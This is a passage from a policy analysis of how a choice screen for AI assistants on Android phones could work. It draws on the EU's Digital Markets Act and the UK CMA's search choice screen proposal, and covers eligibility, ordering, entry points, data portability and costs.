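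Several groups want to make it routine for people to move their data between AI assistants. The Data Transfer Initiative's *AI & Data Portability* warns that people who have spent years training an assistant risk being "trapped by their own data". In *Protocols and Power*, Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) propose that leading AI apps share their memories with other apps through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI systems to data and tools. Companies now store memories in incompatible formats, so Kryvoblotskyi, Stulova and Hamolia (2026) propose a common one in *Memory Belongs to the User*. They also want people to be able to prove that a company has deleted their memories.

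Article 6(9) of the DMA already requires gatekeepers to let people move their data out of designated services, free of charge and in real time. Some respondents to the Commission's consultation asked for the DMA to cover chat history, which may therefore take less change than they think. If the Commission designated Gemini as a virtual assistant, Google would have to offer this data transfer as well as a choice screen. For now, people depend on the export tools companies choose to provide.

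Memory is the difference that makes the timing of a choice screen matter most. People who see the screen before they have built up a history with an assistant lose nothing by choosing another. If they see it three years later, most may keep the assistant they have, unless they can transfer what it remembers about them to a new one.

### Free and paid versions

AI companies have to pay for the computing behind every answer, and they often keep their best models for subscribers. Search engines have running costs too, but they usually give everyone the same free service and earn money from advertising. Zou found that 32% of ChatGPT's users and 18% of Gemini's had a paid plan, including plans paid for by an employer or school.

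An assistant's name on a choice screen covers several products of different quality. In the Dutch audit, Gemini used 3.5 Flash-Lite by default for logged-out users, and ChatGPT didn't show which model it used for them. Someone could pick an assistant because of a review of its best model and get a weaker one.

Advertising is another way to pay for free answers. In August 2026, OpenAI extended advertising in ChatGPT to 31 European markets. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite research in which the ads were most likely to appear when people asked what to buy, in 10% to 14% of sessions. The company that pays for the answer may then have an interest in what the answer recommends.

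A place on a choice screen could also lose a small company money, because the company pays for every answer its assistant gives. Suppose a million people choose a new European assistant and each makes 300 requests a month, at €0.001 per request. Answering them costs the company €300,000 a month. If 5% of those people pay €10 a month, it takes in €500,000, but if only 2% do, it takes in €200,000 and loses €100,000 a month. At that rate, the loss would grow as more people chose the assistant.

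In Ostrovsky's account of Google's choice screen auctions, every new user was worth money to the search engine. That may not hold for assistants, because a free user may cost more to serve than they bring in. A company as rich as Google can absorb those losses for years. A smaller one might have to limit requests or use a cheaper model, so people who had just chosen its assistant would get a worse version of it.

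The EU's July decision may help a little, since it gives rivals access to the models that run on the phone. Rivals could use those models to handle simple requests without paying for a data centre.

A choice screen for assistants would need a rule about what the free version must include. Google requires a search app to provide its full search service without prompting people to upgrade to another app. Applying the full-service requirement literally could exclude nearly all assistants, but having no requirement would let a company use its place on the list to advertise a subscription.

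### Search engines and browsers change too

Search engine owners have always been able to change their service after people choose it, so it would be easy to exaggerate these differences between search engines and assistants. Companies have complained to the CMA that Google alters its search without giving them enough notice. Google also removed maps from its results in the EU without giving people a say.

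The biggest recent change is that search engines now write answers. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues recovered a substantial AI Overview in 134 of 351 Google searches (38%). Someone who picked Google on the choice screen in 2024 chose a service that mostly gave them links. That choice now also gives them an AI service, although the choice screen included no question about one.

Browsers are also gaining AI assistants. Google offers a version of Gemini in Chrome, and Microsoft built Copilot into Edge. A person who sets up a new phone may therefore end up with one AI service in the search box, another in the browser and a third that opens with the power button, without thinking of any of these choices as being about AI.

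Companies disagree about whether this makes chatbots search engines. OpenAI (2026) told the CMA in March that services such as ChatGPT are "functionally very similar" to AI Overviews and AI Mode. The CMA already treats both as part of Google's search service, so OpenAI argued for simple entry rules that would let services like ChatGPT onto the search choice screen. OpenAI would benefit from this, but the comparison is hard to dispute when ChatGPT answers a question by searching the web.

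An anonymous *Submission to the Competition and Markets Authority* instead calls for separate choice screens for search engines and chatbots, because people who choose a search engine expect a list of web results and may be surprised to get a conversation. This argument is less convincing now that Google puts generated answers in its results. But looking something up still differs from asking a phone to send a message, and ChatGPT can do both.

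People still reach these services in distinct ways, by typing into a search box, tapping a link or holding down a button. A phone can let them choose what each of those actions opens, even if Perplexity or ChatGPT is a sensible choice for more than one. The DMA instead ties each choice to a legal category of service.

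## What would a choice screen for AI assistants have to specify?

A rule for assistants would have to specify which products qualify, how phones list and describe them, which controls open the chosen one, when people choose again, who shows the screen and who pays. The controls matter most, because a Galaxy owner who picks ChatGPT but still gets Gemini from the Side button has gained very little.

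The closest thing to a draft specification is the CMA's (2026) September proposal to let AI assistants onto Google's search choice screen in the UK. Wraight (2026) reported on 5 November that the regulator had not yet decided. The proposal covers the search box rather than the assistant opened by the power button, but most of its design questions also apply to a choice screen for assistants.

### Which products count as assistants?

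The CMA's January draft required a search service to handle the full range of searches using the web, give people the experience they expect from a search box, be seen as a search service by many UK users, and have general search at its core. In September the CMA dropped the last requirement, which had effectively excluded conversational assistants, according to Rijo (2026) in *CMA would put AI assistants on a 12-slot Google choice screen*.

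An eligibility test for assistants could start from what people use the assistant button for. An app might qualify if it can take a spoken request, answer it, and do a few basic jobs such as setting a timer or calling a contact. Google doesn't have to open most of the Android features that Gemini uses until August 2027, so before then a strict version of this test could exclude many rivals because they can't get the access they need, while a looser version would admit chatbots that can't do these basic jobs.

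The UK has also debated whether its search choice screen should include AI assistants. According to Rijo's *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants* (2026), two respondents said AI services would handle navigational searches badly, such as when someone types a website's name to reach it. OpenAI wanted broader criteria. Google is contesting the plan to list assistants, according to EconoTimes' *Google Challenges UK Plan to Include AI Assistants on Search Choice Screens* (2026).

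Publishers object for a different reason. The News Media Association wants assistants kept off the screen until the CMA's designation of Google, which covers search, also includes the Gemini assistant. It fears that readers will move to services that ignore publishers' technical controls and send them few visitors. The CMA's answer is to require listed services to attribute publishers' content. That seems reasonable, but a regulator could keep adding worthwhile conditions until only large companies could afford to meet them.

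### Security and safety conditions

The EU will soon have a security test that could also be used for a choice screen. From May 2027, assistants can apply for the certificate that Google may require before it gives them deeper access to Android.

Requiring the certificate for a place on the list would be the cautious option, but it would give Google influence over which rivals people see, because Google approves the certifiers. The alternative is to list any assistant that passes basic checks and require the certificate only for sensitive features, such as operating other apps. Some people would then choose an assistant that can't do everything Gemini can, and the list would have to show this. This still looks like the better option, because a phone can deny an assistant a dangerous permission without keeping it off the list.

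The rule would also need to specify what happens when an assistant loses its certificate after people have chosen it. If their phones went back to Gemini, Google would gain users by suspending a rival. Showing these users the list again would avoid this.

A choice screen would also have to account for age limits. A phone that a parent sets up for a ten-year-old should offer only assistants that accept children that age, so some children would see a much shorter list.

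### How many assistants, and in what order?

The UK plan allows up to 12 services. If more qualify, Google would list the five most popular and draw the other seven at random. The table compares this with the EU's rule for search engines and with a fully random draw, assuming 25 assistants qualify.

| Rule | Five most popular appear on | Next three appear on | Other 17 appear on |
|---|---|---|---|
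| EU: the eight most popular | 100% of screens | 100% | 0% |
| UK: five most popular, seven at random | 100% | 35% | 35% |
| 12 drawn at random | 48% | 48% | 48% |

DuckDuckGo told the CMA that the regulator's rule would favour Google and the makers of the largest AI apps (Rijo, 2026, *DuckDuckGo says UK choice screen plan leaves 30 million Android phones out*). It has a point, since the top five would appear almost three times as often as the others. But a fully random draw would leave ChatGPT off more than half of all screens, and people who wanted it would reasonably think the screen was broken. The UK's compromise suits assistants fairly well, because a new one may be good but not yet well known. The January draft would also have let people look up any qualifying service that wasn't on their list.

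A choice screen would also have to specify how to measure popularity. For the first six months, Google could use Play Store downloads. After that, it would use the share of people who choose a service when they see it. The second measure is better for assistants, because install counts could overstate Gemini's popularity if they included phones that came with it preinstalled.

Under the UK plan, the list would be in random order and people would have to scroll through all of it. At the roundtable summarised in the CMA's *Proposed User Choice CR Roundtable* (2026), a search engine company cited research in favour of also barring Google from the top places. The CMA replied that it didn't want to obstruct people who prefer Google and hoped random order would be enough.

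### What to tell people about each one

In the UK plan, an introductory page would explain what a search service is. Google and each provider would agree on a short description for the provider's entry that says whether the service charges for access or limits free use. The CMA cites an experiment by the consumer organisation BEUC in which such an explanation made people pause and think about which search engine suited them.

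Price and limits matter even more for assistants, because free and paid versions differ so much. The description could also cover whether employees can read conversations and whether answers contain advertising. But each added fact makes people less likely to read the rest. Google would also influence how its rivals describe themselves. An independent body could approve the descriptions instead, although it might struggle to keep up with companies that change their models every few months.

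Trying an assistant could teach people more than any description of it. The CMA wants people to be able to "test-drive" a search service for at least a week, then confirm or change their choice. *Shaping Competition in the Digital Age*, a response from academics, welcomed the idea. Google told the CMA that manufacturers would probably have to add a button and a notification, and that the feature could conflict with settings people had already changed.

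Asking people to confirm their choice also affects the result. In the American search experiment, Bing ended with a much smaller share of the people who had to choose again than of those who were not asked again. A rival would gain more users without the second question, but partly because some people would forget to switch, so the question is still worth asking.

### What should follow the choice?

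People can install several assistants without any trouble. The difficulty starts when two of them want the same button.

The simplest rule would give the chosen assistant Android's assistant role and nothing else. That wouldn't be enough on a Samsung Galaxy phone, where the Side button has its own setting. A broader rule would give the assistant every entry point, including the wake word and the gesture at the bottom of the screen, but some assistants may not support all of them.

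The CMA faced the same problem with search. Its January draft applies the choice to the home screen search box and Chrome's address bar, which each handle at least a billion searches a month on Android in the UK. It leaves out Circle to Search, which handles at most 100 million. The CMA was unsure whether rivals could replace the smaller features, and requiring them to do so might have left fewer rivals on the choice screen.

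A sensible compromise would be to always give the chosen assistant the button, along with every other entry point it supports. Owners might then find that two gestures open different assistants and not understand why, so the phone would have to display an explanation.

The rule could also cover icon placement. The consumer group Which? (2026) wants Google to install the chosen search provider's own search box on the home screen. Apple's later browser choice screen put the chosen browser in the dock. Open Web Advocacy cites DuckDuckGo's finding that retention improved nine times more among people who saw that screen than among those who saw the earlier one. Apple also made six other changes that the campaigners had asked for, so the dock may not explain all of the difference. Places in the dock are scarce and manufacturers can sell them, so a rule that reserved one would cost manufacturers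 money.

### When to ask again

In January the CMA proposed a full, unskippable screen every year. By September this had become a small, dismissible notification linked to a major software update. Anyone who had made a deliberate choice in the previous six months wouldn't get it.

DuckDuckGo calls the result weaker than what Google already does in the EU. It also complains that roughly 30 million Android phones already in use would get no choice. This is a large gap because people keep their phones for years. In a survey cited by the CMA, 21% of Android users had got their phone three to four years earlier.

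An assistant accumulates information about its user, so asking users every year to choose again may be too late. Asking after a month would reach them when they know what the assistant is like but don't yet have much history with it, but it would add an interruption for those who are already happy.

### Google or the device manufacturer?

Designating Gemini would oblige Google to show the screen, but Samsung decides what the Side button opens at first, and Samsung isn't a gatekeeper.

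Google could make manufacturers connect the assistant button to the choice screen as a condition of its licences. It used similar leverage to get the search and browser screens onto older phones. A licence condition would be quick, but it would give Google more control over Samsung's phones, when the aim is to limit Google's power. A law could instead require manufacturers to connect the button. It would also cover Galaxy phones whose button opens Bixby, but it would take years to pass and would burden small manufacturers that have no assistant of their own.

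The CMA told the roundtable that it wasn't well placed to design the screen, so Google would design it and the CMA would check the result. The academics who liked the test-drive objected to letting Google decide how many services appear, and the September draft now sets a maximum number. Google warned that manufacturers might need special versions of their phones for the UK and might then sell fewer models there. In January the CMA hadn't yet seen clear evidence that manufacturers would have to change their phones.

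### May anyone pay?

Places on the EU's screens are free of charge, and there is good reason to make them free for assistants too. Bidding for each user, as in Google's abandoned auctions, would favour assistants with more advertising or more expensive subscriptions. A flat fee would avoid this problem but shut out small companies.

Manufacturers could instead receive a share of what the chosen assistant earns. This would replace some of their lost income, but if one provider paid a higher share, the manufacturer would want people to choose that provider's assistant. A regulator could set the same percentage for everyone, although it would then be fixing prices in a market that is only a few years old.

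The rule would also have to specify whether companies can pay for prominent placement outside the choice screen. The CMA's draft doesn't cover the contracts under which Google pays for such placement. The CMA said it would consider them separately, in light of the American search case.

### An illustration: a new Galaxy in France

In this invented example, the Commission has designated Gemini, and Claire buys a Galaxy phone in Lyon in late 2027.

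Claire turns the phone on, picks French, connects to Wi-Fi and signs in to her Google account. She chooses a search engine from a list, but gets no list of browsers because Samsung's own browser is the default. Next she reaches the screen for choosing an assistant.

On a single-choice screen, she scrolls through 12 names and picks the assistant made by Mistral, a French AI company. The phone downloads it and assigns it the assistant role, the Side button and any other entry point the assistant supports. When set-up ends, she holds down the Side button. Mistral's assistant opens, asks to use the microphone and answers her question. When she asks it to text her sister, it asks for access to her messages.

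If the screen assigns assistants to entry points, a user has to choose which assistant the button opens, which one answers when she speaks, and which one opens when she holds the bottom of the screen. She might pick Mistral's for the button, but Gemini for the other two because she has been telling Google to set timers for years.

| | Single choice | Choice for each entry point |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about assistants | 1 | 3 |
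| Time, at 25 seconds per question | 25 seconds | 75 seconds |
| Side button opens | Mistral's assistant | Mistral's assistant |
| Voice reaches | Mistral's assistant | Gemini |
| Holding the bottom of the screen opens | Mistral's assistant, if supported | Gemini |
| What could go wrong | "Hey Google" stops working and she doesn't know why | She taps through the last two questions without reading them |

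Her first press of the button has the same result either way, but the results differ later, when she is cooking and wants a timer. She gets what she wants if the screen asks three questions, but someone who uses one assistant for everything would have to give the same answer three times.

A single question would provide most of the benefit with less effort. The phone could apply the answer everywhere and offer a link for people who want different assistants for the button and for voice.

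Under either design, Claire might hold the button before the assistant she chose has finished downloading. Opening Gemini would give Google the first chance to impress her, so the phone should show the download's progress or let her pick an assistant that is already installed.

### What the UK, Japan and Microsoft have changed so far

Apple and Microsoft have already made buttons configurable, but neither change asks people to choose an assistant.

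Japan's Mobile Software Competition Act, the law behind its search and browser choice screens, took full effect in December 2025. That month, Apple gave iPhone owners in Japan a setting that lets the side button open another company's voice assistant if the developer has added support for it. Galaxy owners can already do nearly the same thing with the Side button. In May 2025, Bloomberg reported that Apple planned to let iPhone owners in the EU replace Siri as their default voice assistant, but that was a year before Apple's dispute with the Commission over the new Siri.

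Microsoft's Copilot key works similarly. It can open another app if its developer has packaged and signed it in the format Microsoft requires. Most serious developers can meet this modest security condition.

| Measure | Does the device ask? | What the choice controls |
|---|---|---|
| UK proposal for Google | Yes, at first use, with a yearly reminder | Search box and Chrome, with AI assistants among the options |
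| Japan's choice screens | Yes | Search engine and browser |
| iPhone side button in Japan | No, the owner changes a setting | The assistant that the button opens |
| Copilot key on Windows | No, the owner changes a setting | The app that the key opens |

No one has yet combined a choice screen with control over which assistant the phone's button opens. The UK plan comes closest to providing the choice screen, but a publisher at the CMA's roundtable pointed to a possible gap by asking what would happen as assistants moved from the browser to the device itself. The CMA said only that it was considering wider developments in assistants across its work on search and mobile platforms.

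### Would something simpler work?

A settings menu is the simplest alternative to a choice screen. It interrupts nobody and suits people who already know which assistant they want, but people who never open it will keep the default. The menu could still be much better than today's if one setting controlled the assistant role, the Side button and the wake word.

During the DMA review, some respondents proposed a much stronger measure: banning gatekeepers from preinstalling their own apps or making them the default. The Commission thought it premature to take a position, and says in its questions and answers that it is too early for a major revision of the law.

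Samsung isn't a gatekeeper, so it could go on preinstalling Gemini under its contract with Google unless such a ban covered that arrangement too. If it did, Samsung could assign the assistant button to Bixby or sell the position to OpenAI, and the phone's owner still wouldn't have chosen. If no company could set a default, the first press of the button would open nothing, so the phone would still need a choice screen.

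Limits on exclusive deals, like those in the American judgment, would let manufacturers carry several assistants without losing Google's payments. Rivals could get onto phones more easily, but the manufacturer would still decide which assistant the button opens. The limits would work best alongside a choice screen, because a free choice matters less if Google can buy every other prominent place on the phone.

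Regulators could also do nothing more until they see what the Commission's July order achieves. That would be reasonable, since people are already finding ChatGPT without help and the order should make rival assistants more capable from 2027. The drawback is that people will spend that time building up history with whichever assistant their phone opened first.

### The case against another set-up prompt

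People setting up a phone want to start using it, but they already have to get through accounts, permissions, a list of search engines and sometimes a list of browsers. ICLE, an American law and economics think tank, argues that repeated prompts would take time and attention from millions of people whose preferences are already settled. It describes the effects of earlier choice screens as modest and short-lived.

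The effect of choice screens on search can fairly be called modest. In the best evidence on browsers, Firefox's gain grew over time, so the effect there wasn't short-lived. Choosing also takes little time. The CMA assumes 25 seconds, which it valued in January at just under 14p, using average wages, and in September at 5p, using a lower figure for people's free time.

Fatigue may affect how well people choose more than how long they take. Someone who has just scrolled through a list of search engines may tap the first assistant they recognise, which will usually be Gemini or ChatGPT. The assistant choice screen could then reinforce the lead of those assistants and make it look as if people had chosen them freely. One remedy is to replace the page that now introduces Gemini during set-up with the choice screen, so that set-up takes hardly any longer.

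Google also argues that prompts outside set-up interrupt people when they aren't thinking about the subject, and that they could make Android less attractive than the iPhone. The CMA answers that Google regularly interrupts people with its own prompts. Google's response to the January draft accepted that carefully designed measures can benefit consumers but called the whole package disproportionate. The Commission acknowledges that under the DMA people may have to make choices they didn't face before, but expects the inconvenience to fade as they get used to them.

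It may be hard to tell whether a choice screen for AI assistants has failed. The CMA intends to judge its search screen mainly by whether people learn more about the alternatives and engage with the choice, with switching as only part of the evidence. That is reasonable, because some people will look at the list and still prefer Google. But a regulator that doesn't say in advance what result would count as failure could keep a useless screen in place for years.

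Manufacturers have the most to lose. If every owner had to choose an assistant, Samsung could no longer promise Google that the Side button would open Gemini, and it might raise phone prices to make up for the lost income. It could still sell preinstallation, icon placement and advertising, but those are probably worth less than the button.

This loss is hard to avoid, because Google is largely paying to reach people who would never have chosen for themselves. The more of them a choice screen persuades to choose, the less manufacturers can sell to Google. If Google kept paying manufacturers as much after the screen arrived, that would suggest it didn't expect the screen to change very much.
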